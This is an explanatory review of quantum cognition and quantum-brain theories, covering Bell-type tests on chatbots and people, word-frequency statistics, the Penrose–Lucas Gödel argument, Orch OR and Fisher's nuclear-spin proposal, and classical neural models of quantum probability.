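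### Why 4 is beyond quantum theory and easy for a program

According to a critical comment by Sienicki (2026), Aerts and colleagues described the value of 4 as a sign of much stronger entanglement in the first version of their chatbot study. Sienicki objected that 4 is more than entanglement can produce in a Bell test.

The quantum limit follows from a short argument. When Ann and Ben measure separate parts of a system, each correlation equals the dot product of two arrows of length 1, one for Ann's question and one for Ben's. Call the arrows **a**, **a′**, **b** and **b′**. The CHSH value is then

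**b′** · (**a′** + **a**) + **b** · (**a′** − **a**).

Each dot product is at most the length of the arrow in brackets. By the parallelogram law, the squares of those two lengths add up to 4. The sum of the lengths is largest when both are √2, which gives 2√2, or about 2.83. The sum can't reach 4, because both lengths would have to be 2 and their squares would then add up to 8.

A classical program that sees both choices can reach 4 with a table of four answers:

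- For Horse or Bear with Growls or Whinnies, answer "The Horse Whinnies".
- For Horse or Bear with Snorts or Meows, answer "The Horse Snorts".
- For Tiger or Cat with Growls or Whinnies, answer "The Tiger Growls".
- For Tiger or Cat with Snorts or Meows, answer "The Cat Meows".

The program breaks the rule that each answer may depend only on its own question by picking "Snorts" when the animal is a horse and "Meows" when it is a cat. A language model can do the same because the animals and the sounds are both in its text.

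Sienicki made this point in terms of Bell's assumptions. A prompt affects the model's internal state, so the experimenter cannot treat that state as independent of the questions. Sienicki suggested a stricter test that gives randomly chosen questions to two isolated copies of a model and starts a new chat for every trial. One copy would choose the animal without seeing the sounds, and the other would choose the sound without seeing the animals. Bell's proof already shows that if the copies run on ordinary computers, their expected CHSH value cannot exceed 2, whatever they have learned and even if they share the same random numbers.

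Sienicki also questioned the statistics for the human experiment. Aerts and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.017 from a t-test, which requires a separate measurement from each participant, but the CHSH value is calculated from totals for the whole group. The criticism is fair but has little effect on the conclusion. If the four items are treated as independent samples, the standard error is about 0.17, so 2.42 is still more than two standard errors above 2. The main problem is how to interpret a value above 2.

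### The reply of September 2026

Sassoli de Bianchi and Leporini (2026), two of the researchers behind the chatbot study, agreed that future experiments should use independent sessions, random orders and explicit resets. They described their work as exploratory and wrote that its main aim was to find out whether chatbots would readily produce response patterns like those of people.

On the marginal law, they defend a broader meaning of entanglement as a connection between things, which for concepts is a connection of meaning. Such a connection may or may not obey the marginal law, depending on the experiment. They accept that Contextuality-by-Default answers a precise and important question, but not that it decides whether entanglement in their sense is present. They add that some analyses of Bell tests in physics have also reported failures of the marginal law, and that these are not always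 experimental errors.

Researchers may define entanglement broadly, as long as they say they are doing so. But under this definition, entanglement is no longer evidence against a classical explanation, since a table of animals and their sounds also connects concepts by meaning. The failures of the marginal law in "The Animal Acts" also don't closely resemble the small ones in physics experiments. The shifts are larger than 50 percentage points for three of the four choices, and any reader who knows the animals would expect them.

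Sassoli de Bianchi and Leporini also agreed that using vectors does not make a system quantum, since classical physics uses them too. They said they were not claiming that the vector spaces inside language models are automatically those of quantum theory, and they called the relation between the two an open problem. This position is more cautious than the talk of a shared quantum organisation of meaning.

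### Counting words like particles

The chatbot study's second argument is based on word counts. In physics, identical quantum particles called bosons tend to gather in the same state. Bose–Einstein statistics is the formula for how many occupy each energy level. Classical particles follow a different formula, Maxwell–Boltzmann statistics.

Aerts and colleagues applied both formulas to stories by ChatGPT and Gemini. They ranked the words in each story by how often they appeared and gave the most common word the lowest energy. In Gemini's story about Winnie-the-Pooh, which had 2,861 words, the energy of the word with rank i was E = (i − 1)^0.8. They chose the exponent 0.8 because it gave the best fit. The formulas for the number of appearances are

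Bose–Einstein: 1 / (A × e^(E/B) − 1)

Maxwell–Boltzmann: 1 / (C × e^(E/D)).

The researchers set the constants so that each formula gave the right total number of words and total energy. The Bose–Einstein curve fitted much better, as it had for stories by people. They concluded that meaning binds words in a story much as quantum coherence binds bosons.

Sienicki replied that ranking words by frequency and calling the rank "energy" does not measure anything like energy. Over a wide range of words, moreover, the Bose–Einstein formula is almost the same as a familiar rule of linguistics. Zipf's law states that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, and the Zipf–Mandelbrot law adds a constant to the rank. When E is much smaller than B, e^(E/B) is close to 1 + E/B, and the Bose–Einstein formula becomes

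1 / ((A − 1) + (A/B) × E).

The published predictions for Gemini's story imply that A is about 1.0054 and B about 236. The simplified formula is then roughly 234 / (E + 1.26), with no exponential and nothing specific to bosons. It does about as well as the original:

| Word | Appearances | Bose–Einstein | Maxwell–Boltzmann | 234 / (E + 1.26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 132 | 185 | 23 | 186 |
| the | 98 | 103 | 23 | 104 |
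| Pooh | 46 | 43 | 21 | 43 |
| not | 7 | 6.5 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| you're | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The Maxwell–Boltzmann curve is a weak comparison for the Bose–Einstein formula because it falls too evenly to match any ordinary text. Sienicki recommended comparing the formula with the Zipf–Mandelbrot law and other standard models of word counts.

In a separate comment, M. Sienicki and K. Sienicki pointed out that shuffling the words of a story destroys its meaning but leaves every word count unchanged, so the shuffled text fits the Bose–Einstein formula exactly as well as the original. Sassoli de Bianchi and Leporini accepted this and said they had never claimed otherwise. In their view, the fit matters only alongside other evidence that a system adapts its language to different contexts. They also agreed that a word's energy should ideally be defined without using its frequency, perhaps from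 the effort of producing and understanding the word, but they maintained that the present ranking is more than a convention.

If we need the other evidence to show that the system handles meaning, the word counts add little. They do not distinguish a story from a shuffled list, or quantum statistics from a rule that linguists have used for decades.

### The Snow Queen

The strongest evidence for contextuality in people comes from researchers who had found none in earlier experiments. In *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017) suspected that the correlations in those experiments had been too weak to outweigh the shifts, so they designed a test to make the CHSH value as high as possible.

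They told participants about four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story *The Snow Queen*. Gerda and the Snow Queen are both beautiful, but Gerda is kind and the Snow Queen is evil. The troll and the old Finn woman are both unattractive, but the troll is evil and the Finn woman is kind. Each participant saw two characters and two characteristics on one screen, and had to choose one of each so that they matched the story. A total of 1,799 people completed the task, divided at random among four pairings:

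| Characters | Characteristics | Matching answers | Share who gave one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerda or the troll | Beautiful or unattractive | Gerda and beautiful, troll and unattractive | 425 of 447 |
| Gerda or the troll | Kind or evil | Gerda and kind, troll and evil | 429 of 453 |
| Snow Queen or old Finn woman | Beautiful or unattractive | Snow Queen and beautiful, Finn woman and unattractive | 410 of 446 |
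| Snow Queen or old Finn woman | Kind or evil | Snow Queen and evil, Finn woman and kind | 388 of 453 |

Gerda, the Snow Queen, "beautiful" and "kind" each score +1. If everyone follows the story, the first three correlations are 1 and the last is −1, so the CHSH value is 4. With the mistakes included, the numbers in the table give 0.90 + 0.89 + 0.84 + 0.71, or about 3.35.

The Snow Queen task's design also limits the shifts. In "The Animal Acts", Tiger or Cat with Snorts or Meows has only one natural answer, so the pairing pushes almost everyone towards "Cat" and "Meows". In the Snow Queen task, every pairing has two correct answers that use opposite options. People with no preference between the two will choose each option about half the time in every pairing, so the marginal law will hold.

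In practice people had preferences, and the marginal law failed, but the shifts were too small to explain such a high CHSH value. Cervantes and Dzhafarov reported strong contextuality beyond direct influence.

One possible criticism was that choosing a character and choosing a characteristic are very different tasks. Irina Basieva, Cervantes, Dzhafarov and Khrennikov discussed this criticism in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018; journal publication 2019). They reported a further series of experiments and again concluded that contextuality remained.

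Yearsley and Halliwell (2019), in *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences*, disagreed. They built a model without contextuality, in which one choice directly influences the other, and showed that it explains the data. They argued that Contextuality-by-Default does not detect every form of direct influence. They also doubted that any psychological data could conclusively show contextuality that direct influence cannot explain.

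The Snow Queen task shows how an influence can escape detection. Suppose each participant tosses a coin to choose between Gerda and the troll, then picks the matching characteristic. The character completely determines the characteristic, but half the participants choose "beautiful" and half choose "unattractive", so the overall percentages do not shift. The correction subtracts only influences that change those percentages, and therefore misses this one.

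The experiments therefore establish a pattern in people's choices that is contextual under Contextuality-by-Default. They do not show that the pattern needs an unusual cause, because participants were told to make their two choices match.

### Contextuality in a network that is known to be classical

Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025), in *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, ran a Bell-type test for contextuality in which language models interpreted ambiguous expressions. The average CHSH values ranged from 1.2 to 2.8. The researchers took the values above 2 as evidence that an expression gets its meaning only when someone interprets it. As "The Animal Acts" shows, a value above 2 does not support that conclusion unless the marginal law holds or the researchers correct for its failure.

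Kang describes several studies that do use a correction. Lo and colleagues tested BERT, a neural network that predicts missing words, on sentences where the reader must work out which words refer to the same thing. They found contextuality on a large scale, both with Contextuality-by-Default and with a related method. Kumar and colleagues also reported context-dependence that direct influence could not explain when language models had to work out what a pronoun referred to. Tuan found no contextuality in a pilot study of AI agents for businesses, and Kang did not establish it for any pair of questions when testing question order in Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

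The positive results are informative because researchers know how these networks work. BERT is a classical neural network, so if its outputs are contextual, contextuality can arise in a classical machine. Finding it in people's answers therefore cannot show that the brain isn't classical.

A very simple program can produce the strongest contextuality possible:

1. Read both questions.
2. Toss a coin, and answer the first question with +1 or −1 accordingly.
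3. If the questions are A and B, give the opposite score for the second question. Otherwise, give the same score.

The CHSH value is 4, and every answer has a probability of one half in every pairing, so the marginal law holds exactly and there is nothing to subtract.

Bell tests in physics can rule out programs like this because the two measurements are made far apart. In the most careful experiments, both finish before light could carry a message from one to the other. The parts of one brain are not separated in this way, since nerve signals can cross the brain many times while a person reads and answers two questions. Two questions in a language model's text are not separated either.

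Tull and Ozawa still think it is worth looking for human judgments that meet all their conditions. Such data would rule out classical models in which two mental processes run side by side without exchanging information, and many Bayesian models of the mind use separate variables for separate features of the world. The data would not rule out classical models in which the processes communicate. Tull and Ozawa cite a 2025 article by Khrennikov and Makiko Yamada on how networks of classical neurons could produce violations of Bell's inequality.

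## Penrose and Hameroff: the claim that the brain uses quantum physics

Statistics about people's answers cannot show whether the brain uses quantum physics, so the claim that it does needs other evidence. The best-known case for it comes from the physicist Roger Penrose. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued from mathematical logic that mathematicians can grasp truths that no computer could reach, and that their brains must therefore use physics that no computer can simulate. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggested that this physics operates in microtubules, the protein tubes that help neurons keep their shape. In their joint theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), quantum states in microtubules collapse in a non-computable way, and the collapses influence thought.

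### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system S with enough arithmetic has a sentence, G(S), that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S is sound, it cannot prove G(S), because proving it would make it false. G(S) is therefore true if S is sound.

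The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this theorem into an argument against machine minds in 1961. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A computer that produces theorems of arithmetic works like some formal system S.
2. That computer cannot produce G(S).
3. A human can see that G(S) is true.
4. So the human mind is not that computer.

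Adding G(S) to the computer's axioms does not help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence of its own.

Step 3 is open to doubt, because a person can be sure of G(S) only if they know that S is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that a sound machine could also prove "if S is consistent, then G(S) is true", but not that S is consistent. If S were as complicated as a brain, people might not be able to prove its consistency either.

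Another objection is that people contradict themselves. Lucas replied that people treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. Critics add that a person's beliefs could contain a hidden contradiction that is never used, a possibility Lucas himself mentioned.

Penrose (1996) answered nine critics in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*. One of them, Drew McDermott, had pointed to a false proof of the four-colour theorem that mathematicians accepted from 1879 to 1890. Penrose replied that such errors can be corrected, and that his argument concerns the ideal of what mathematicians could in principle establish by correct proof. He accepted that individual mathematicians, and even the whole community, may fall short of this ideal.

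This idealisation protects the argument from the objection that mathematicians make errors, but it weakens the argument's link to the brain. Real mathematicians might be computable even if the ideal one is not. Penrose conceded that this might not seem unreasonable, but asked how purely computational beings could aim for a non-computable standard and recognise when they had missed it. His question is a fair challenge to his critics, but it does not prove that real brains do anything non-computable.

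Other critics note that a person's lifetime output is finite, so some program could reproduce it from a stored list. Penrose objected that a list covering every possible conversation would be exponentially larger than anything a person stores, and that whoever filled it in would need the understanding in question. Quantum modellers similarly criticize classical models that merely restate the data.

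Penrose also rejected the idea that mathematicians follow an algorithm too complicated for them to know. He argued that an algorithm for subtle mathematics would have given our ancestors no selective advantage. If engineers built a robot mathematician, they would at least know the procedures that produced it. But engineers can know how to train a neural network without knowing whether all the mathematical statements it produces will be true. Chalmers made the related point that such a network need not contain axioms and rules that anyone could inspect.

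### Penrose's newer argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument that does not require anyone to analyse the system:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof open to human mathematicians. Penrose shortens this to "I am F".
2. Mathematicians trust their methods of proof, so if I am F, then F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the extra assumption "I am F".
3. The Gödel sentence G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
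4. But I have just inferred G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, and F′ should contain every such inference.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers found this argument more challenging but traced the contradiction to step 2. He showed that certainty about one's own consistency leads any reasoner, computable or not, into contradiction. Take a sentence H that is equivalent to "I do not believe H". A reasoner can work out that believing H would make its beliefs contradictory. If it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe H. That conclusion is equivalent to H, so the reasoner now believes H and has contradicted itself.

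Penrose replied that the reasoner only needs to trust itself about statements that a particular computation never halts. H is not a statement of this type. He described an imaginary reasoner that asserts all the true statements of this type and nothing else, and can trust itself without contradiction.

The reply shows that limited self-trust is possible, but the argument must also handle the assumption "I am F" within a formal system. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that this requires notions of truth and provability that apply even to sentences about truth and provability. Koellner identified a system with such notions and used it to prove the weaker conclusion Gödel had argued for in 1951, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. A defender of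 machine minds can accept the second possibility.

### What machine mathematics has and has not settled

Penrose also doubted that a computer-controlled robot could hold a fluent, intelligent-sounding conversation like the one he wrote for a fictional robot mathematician. Language models now hold such conversations on ordinary hardware.

Machines have also produced original mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved several famous open problems.

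These results count heavily against the claim that machines cannot do original mathematics, but they do not settle the Gödel argument. A computer-checked proof shows that a theorem follows from a fixed set of axioms, and Penrose never denied that computers can reach such theorems. His argument concerns truths that people could know but that no single fixed system could prove. Most human proofs don't support his argument, because nearly all published mathematics follows from the standard axioms of set theory.

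### Why a quantum computer would not be enough

If Penrose is right, the brain needs non-computable physics, and quantum computing does not provide it. A quantum computer's memory consists of qubits, and describing the state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers. Each operation multiplies these numbers by a matrix, and the squared length of a projection gives the probability of each measurement result. An ordinary computer can do this arithmetic to any required accuracy, although the computation required can grow very quickly with n.

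The randomness of the results does not let a quantum computer compute more functions. If a random process gives the right answer more than half the time, a classical computer can work through the possible outcomes and choose the most probable answer. A standard quantum computer may be faster on some problems, but it computes no function that a classical computer cannot.

Both sides of the debate have blurred the distinction between quantum computation and non-computable processes. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński's *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* suggests that the non-computable element in human understanding might come from quantum computation in the brain. Tegmark's *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999) attributes to Penrose and others the view that only a quantum computer could simulate a brain successfully. But if the Gödel argument worked, it would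 rule out standard quantum computers as well as classical ones.

Penrose places the non-computability in a theory that would unite quantum and classical physics, which he acknowledges nobody has discovered yet. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls the Gödel argument "a completely distinct issue" from quantum computing in the brain. Building an AI on quantum hardware would therefore not answer Penrose's objection to machine minds.

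### How Orch OR is supposed to work

A microtubule is a hollow cylinder about 24 nanometres wide. Its wall has 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, which can take different shapes. In Orch OR, many tubulins enter a superposition of shapes together. Each shape puts the protein's mass in a slightly different place and so, in Penrose's view, curves space and time differently. He proposes that such a superposition is unstable and collapses by itself after a time

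t = ħ / E,

where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and E is the gravitational energy associated with separating the masses. More tubulins mean a larger E and a faster collapse. Hagan and colleagues calculate that a billion tubulins would collapse after half a second. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, report that the theory originally used 25 milliseconds, to match a 40-hertz brain rhythm, which takes about 20 billion tubulins from a few thousand neurons.

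In the theory, each collapse is also a moment of conscious experience. Chalmers objects that it is no clearer why quantum processes in microtubules should produce experience than why computation should.

### How long could a quantum state last in the brain?

The superposition must survive until gravity collapses it. The usual obstacle is decoherence. When surrounding particles interact with a system, they carry away information about its state, and interference between its possible states disappears.

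Tegmark calculated how long a quantum superposition could last in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would have a million ions in two places at once. A single collision can reveal where an ion is and end the superposition, which would last only 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Brain processes take 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance in a superposition of two places more than 24 nanometres apart and calculated that it would last 10⁻¹³ seconds.

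Hagan and colleagues agree that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and resting, but they dispute Tegmark's figure for microtubules. They argue that he analysed the wrong model, because Orch OR involves shifts in tubulin's shape that separate atomic nuclei by about their own width, a distance some ten million times smaller than the one he used. They also object that his formula makes quantum states last longer as the temperature rises, when heat should destroy them sooner. After adjusting the distance, the electric charges and the properties of the surrounding material, they calculated that the states would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They estimated 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds with ordered water and a gel of the protein actin around the microtubules.

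A separate calculation in *Quantum Models of Mind* gave 10⁻⁹ seconds for one type of interaction with nearby ions and 10⁻¹⁶ for another.

For these figures, the table uses Orch OR's own formula to calculate how many tubulins must share a state for gravity to collapse it in time. It scales up from a billion tubulins and half a second. A human brain contains about 10¹⁹ tubulins.

| Estimate | Duration in seconds | Tubulins needed |
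|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10²¹ |
| *Quantum Models of Mind*, longer estimate | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hagan and colleagues, adjusted formula | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹² |
| Hagan and colleagues, with ordered water and gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 5 × 10¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁹ |

If Tegmark is right, the theory would need about 500 times as much tubulin as a brain contains. The other durations are possible in theory, but even the most favourable requires billions of tubulins to share one quantum state. Larger states also tend to decohere faster, which the table does not take into account. All these figures are calculations, and they differ so widely that only measurements can settle the matter.

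Since 2014, according to Ma and Wang, the theory has also allowed collapses after about 10⁻⁷ seconds. Such a short time makes decoherence easier to avoid but requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins. It is also far shorter than mental events that take hundreds of milliseconds, a difference the theory's supporters try to explain with slow beats between fast microtubule vibrations.

### Fisher's nuclear spins

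The physicist Matthew Fisher (2015) proposed a different site in an article that is also titled *Quantum Cognition* but makes a physical claim about the brain. He suggested that the brain stores quantum information in the nuclei of phosphorus atoms. These nuclei have a property called spin, which makes them act like tiny magnets. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) explains that their spin is one half, the lowest possible non-zero value, so electric fields disturb them less than nuclei with higher spins.

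The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. An enzyme splits a molecule containing two phosphorus atoms into two phosphate ions, whose nuclear spins are entangled.
2. The phosphates join with calcium to form Posner molecules, Ca₉(PO₄)₆, which protect the spins for long periods.
3. Neurons absorb these molecules while recycling the small sacs that hold neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons.
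4. Pairs of Posner molecules bind and break up, releasing calcium that triggers more neurotransmitter. Entanglement between molecules in different neurons could then make their firing correlated.

*Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) describes the binding as the step that reads out the spins, because the spin state affects how a molecule rotates and therefore how likely it is to bind. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) concludes that the mechanism might change reaction rates in a classical brain but would "hardly provide anything like quantum computing".

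The experimental support is weak. Ma and Wang report that nobody has directly observed entanglement between nuclear spins in Posner molecules, and that some calculations predict much shorter lifetimes for it than Fisher did. In one experiment, researchers deepened anaesthesia in mice by lowering the calcium in their brains, then reversed the effect with either calcium-40, which has no nuclear spin, or calcium-43, which has one. The two worked equally well, although nuclear spin should have made a difference if Fisher's mechanism mattered. Lithium isotopes do affect animal behaviour differently, and xenon isotopes differ in strength as anaesthetics, but Ma and Wang point to other possible causes, including ordinary drug chemistry.

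### Light in microtubules

*Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for superradiance, a collective quantum effect, in the protein tubulin, purified from pig brains. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In superradiance, many molecules share the absorbed energy and emit light faster together than they would separately.

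The researchers measured the quantum yield, the share of absorbed photons that a sample re-emits. It was 12.4% for free tryptophan, 10.6% for tryptophan in pairs of tubulin proteins and 17.6% in whole microtubules. The increase from pairs to microtubules is consistent with superradiance. But the team did not measure how quickly the light came out, so it could not confirm faster emission. It also simulated larger structures, such as bundles of microtubules in neurons, but did not measure them. In one simulation, disorder comparable to the heat energy at room temperature cut the superradiant enhancement from about 3,600 times to about 20.

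*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes another experiment, which measured how far absorbed energy travels along a microtubule. The distance was 6.6 nanometres, and it fell to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. The energy therefore travelled less than the length of one pair of tubulins, which is 8 nanometres, whereas Orch OR needs billions of tubulins to share a quantum state.

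These experiments measured ultraviolet light and energy in protein solutions. They did not involve neurons or any operation on stored information. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, a later review that covers the superradiance study, argues that researchers now have good reason to measure quantum coherence in microtubules directly.

### Anaesthetised rats and other tests on living tissue

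Supporters of Orch OR are interested in anaesthetics because these drugs remove consciousness while sparing many other brain functions. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* suggests that anaesthetics bind to tubulin and dampen quantum effects there. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make animals harder to anaesthetise.

Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight rats. They timed how long each rat breathed isoflurane before it could no longer turn itself over. After an injection of epothilone B, which stabilises microtubules, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average.

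All the sessions with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats could have developed a tolerance to isoflurane. The researchers estimated that tolerance could account for about 40 of the 69 seconds. When they left out eight outlying measurements, the likely range for the whole effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, and tolerance could explain most or all of that. Four rats that never received the drug were tested over a longer series of sessions, and they also took 69 seconds longer in late sessions than in early ones.

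Later work gives the drug effect some support. *Conscious active inference II*, by the head of the laboratory that ran the rat study, cites a mouse study as dramatic confirmation. It also cites slight resistance to anaesthesia in surgery patients who had taken similar drugs for cancer. But even a large, reliable effect would only show that microtubules matter for anaesthesia. Microtubules also carry materials around the cell and help connections between neurons change, and a drug could affect these functions without involving any quantum state.

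Ma and Wang describe two other lines of research. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group reported that manipulating microtubule vibrations in cultured neurons changed how the cells fired. This is closer to evidence that microtubules play a role in the brain, but vibrations can be entirely classical, and other laboratories still need to show that these vibrations meet Orch OR's quantum conditions. Christian Kerskens and colleagues reported MRI signals in awake people that rose and fell with the heartbeat, and interpreted them as signs of entanglement. A critic replied that pulsing blood and tissue could produce similar signals. As of April 2026, nobody had published an independent replication.

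### Two independent questions

Quantum cognition does not depend on any of these results, because a classical brain could produce all the order effects and interference that its models describe.

A brain that used quantum physics could also give answers that fit classical probability. Suppose a brain used one set of nuclear spins to answer a question about Clinton and a separate set to answer a question about Gore, and reading one set did not disturb the other. The two questions would be compatible, their order would make no difference, and a single joint distribution would describe the answers to both.

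Even if Orch OR were correct, its collapses would not explain the polls. In a projective model, the state left by the first answer must last until the person answers the second question, usually several seconds later. Orch OR's superpositions last a second at most. Fisher's spins might last longer, but he links them to the firing of neurons, and it would take another theory to connect that firing to how people answer questions.

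## Ordinary neural networks that carry out quantum probability calculations

A quantum model of judgment multiplies, adds and squares numbers, then makes a random choice. An ordinary computer can do all of this, and in principle a network of ordinary neurons can too, without any part of the network being in a quantum state.

### A circuit with two units

The earlier example, with questions A and B at 45 degrees to each other, needs a circuit with only two units, each holding one number:

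1. The units start with the coordinates of the state vector, 0.837 for "yes to B" and 0.548 for "no to B".
2. To prepare for question A, the circuit rotates the state vector. It multiplies both numbers by fixed weights of 0.707, then adds the results to get 0.979 and subtracts them to get 0.204. These are the coordinates for "yes to A" and "no to A".
3. Squaring them gives the probabilities of the two answers, 0.958 and 0.042.
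4. The circuit draws a random number between 0 and 1, and answers yes if it is below 0.958.
5. Feedback sets the unit for the chosen answer to 1 and the other unit to 0.

If question B comes next, another set of weights rotates the vector back. After a yes to A, both units then hold 0.707, so each answer to B has probability 0.5, as in the original calculation.

The interference depends on the feedback. If the circuit rotates the vector for question A and then rotates it back without answering, the units return to 0.837 and 0.548, and "yes to B" still has probability 0.70. If the circuit answers A and resets, the overall probability of "yes to B" falls to 0.50.

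An engineer could read both numbers at any time without disturbing them, which is impossible with the state of a single quantum particle. The circuit is therefore a classical state-changing model whose state is a pair of ordinary numbers. Both numbers are definite even when the circuit is "undecided" between two answers, which means only that the random draw has not happened yet.

Neurons would need a few adjustments. A firing rate cannot be negative, but some coordinates are, such as the −0.156 in the Linda example. One neuron could represent positive values and another negative ones. A complex number consists of two ordinary numbers, so it would need two such pairs. Multiplying complex numbers requires only ordinary multiplication and addition:

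(a + bi)(x + yi) = (ax − by) + (ay + bx)i.

### Vectors in groups of neurons

Stewart and Eliasmith (2013), in *Realistic neurons can compute the operations needed by quantum probability theory*, place quantum cognition in a family of models called vector symbolic architectures. These models represent mental states as vectors that store structured information, and represent thinking as algebraic operations on those vectors. Stewart and Eliasmith argue that quantum probability needs the same operations as the other models, so researchers could adapt existing, biologically realistic models of neurons to carry them out. In *Neural implementation of operations used in quantum cognition* (2017), Busemeyer, Fakhari and Kvam also explored how a neural system could perform these calculations.

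Gregory Scholes's *Quantum-like states on complex synchronized networks* (2024) starts from whole networks of oscillators, which are units that repeat a cycle. Linked oscillators can synchronize, and their shared pattern can be very stable. For example, in a large random network where every oscillator has 20 links, a pattern in which all the units have the same value grows 20-fold when each unit adds up its neighbours' values. Patterns at right angles to it typically grow no more than about 8.7-fold. Because of this gap, small changes to the links have little effect on the shared pattern.

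Scholes uses such patterns as the basic directions of a state space. He designs networks that produce stable superpositions of two basic states, then combines the networks to represent larger systems. The approach assumes that the oscillators synchronise and have suitable links. To model a judgment, such a network would also need a way to produce an answer and reset its state.

### Interfering brain rhythms

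De Barros and Suppes (2009), in *Quantum mechanics, interference, and the brain*, concluded that interference was the only feature of quantum theory relevant to the psychological models, and that classical waves have it too. For example, when a laser beam is split and the halves are recombined, the brightness at a detector depends on whether the waves arrive in step. They proposed that rhythms in the brain could interfere in a similar way.

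De Barros (2012) simulated this idea in *Quantum-like model of behavioral response computation using neural oscillators*. Each oscillator stands for a group of perhaps thousands of neurons that fire at the same frequency. One oscillator represents the stimulus and two represent the possible responses. Excitatory connections synchronize the oscillators, and inhibitory ones keep them out of phase.

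If every wave has amplitude A and the stimulus is out of step with the first response by an angle δ, the average strengths of the combined waves are

first response: A² × (1 + cos δ)

second response: A² × (1 − cos δ).

The model chooses the stronger response. The oscillators start at random points in their cycles, so the same stimulus can lead to different choices.

De Barros applied the model to an experiment by Tversky and Shafir (1992). Stanford students imagined a bet with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100, and said whether they would take the same bet again. Most would accept if they knew they had won the first bet or knew they had lost it, but most would refuse if they didn't know the result. In the simulation, a "won" or a "lost" oscillator is active when the result is known. When the result is unknown, both are active and inhibit each other, which adds further interference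 terms to the strengths of the responses.

| Result of the first bet | Students who would bet again | Simulated choices to bet again |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 69% | 58% |
| Lost | 59% | 63% |
| Unknown | 36% | 36% |

The 1,000 simulated trials reproduced the disjunction effect, but the model bet again more often after a loss than after a win, the opposite of what the students did. De Barros chose the strength of the connection that controls the interference, so the exact match for the unknown result is not a prediction.

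The model suggests a test on living brains. De Barros notes that suppressing inhibitory synapses with a drug should destroy the interference. Such a drug would affect much else in the brain, so the experiment would need careful controls.

The oscillators can produce patterns that are impossible in quantum theory, so they are not simply a quantum model built from neurons. Suppose people answer two out of three yes/no questions, and the answers differ more than two-thirds of the time for every pair. No joint distribution over all three answers can produce this result, because at least two of the three answers must match, so at most two of the three pairs can differ. A projective model cannot produce it either if the questions in each pair are compatible, because it then gives all three a joint distribution. De Barros's *Joint probabilities and quantum cognition* (2012) describes how neural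 oscillators can produce such a pattern.

### A mental state made of signals

*Coupling quantum-like cognition with the neuronal networks within generalized probability theory* (Khrennikov, Ozawa and colleagues, 2024) defines a mental state as a table with an entry for every pair of neurons. Each entry is the probability that one neuron signals the other within a set time, divided by the total of these probabilities so that the entries add up to 1.

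Each possible answer to a question corresponds to a matrix that multiplies this table. The new entries add up to the probability of that answer, and dividing them by their sum gives the next mental state. This procedure belongs to generalised probability theory, which includes classical and quantum probability as special cases.

Their example has two neurons. Suppose that neuron 1 sends 70% of the signals and neuron 2 sends 30%. The two questions then work as follows:

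- **Question A** gets a yes if the signal comes from neuron 1 and a no if it comes from neuron 2. The state keeps only the signals from that neuron.
- **Question B** gets a yes if the signal comes from neuron 2 and a no if it comes from neuron 1. The state then reassigns that neuron's signals to the other neuron.

If A comes first, two yeses are impossible, because a yes to A leaves only signals from neuron 1. If B comes first, two yeses have probability 0.30. The answers also show interference, since a yes to A has probability 0.70 when A is asked alone but 0.30 after B. If the interviewer repeats question B, the answer is always the opposite of the previous one.

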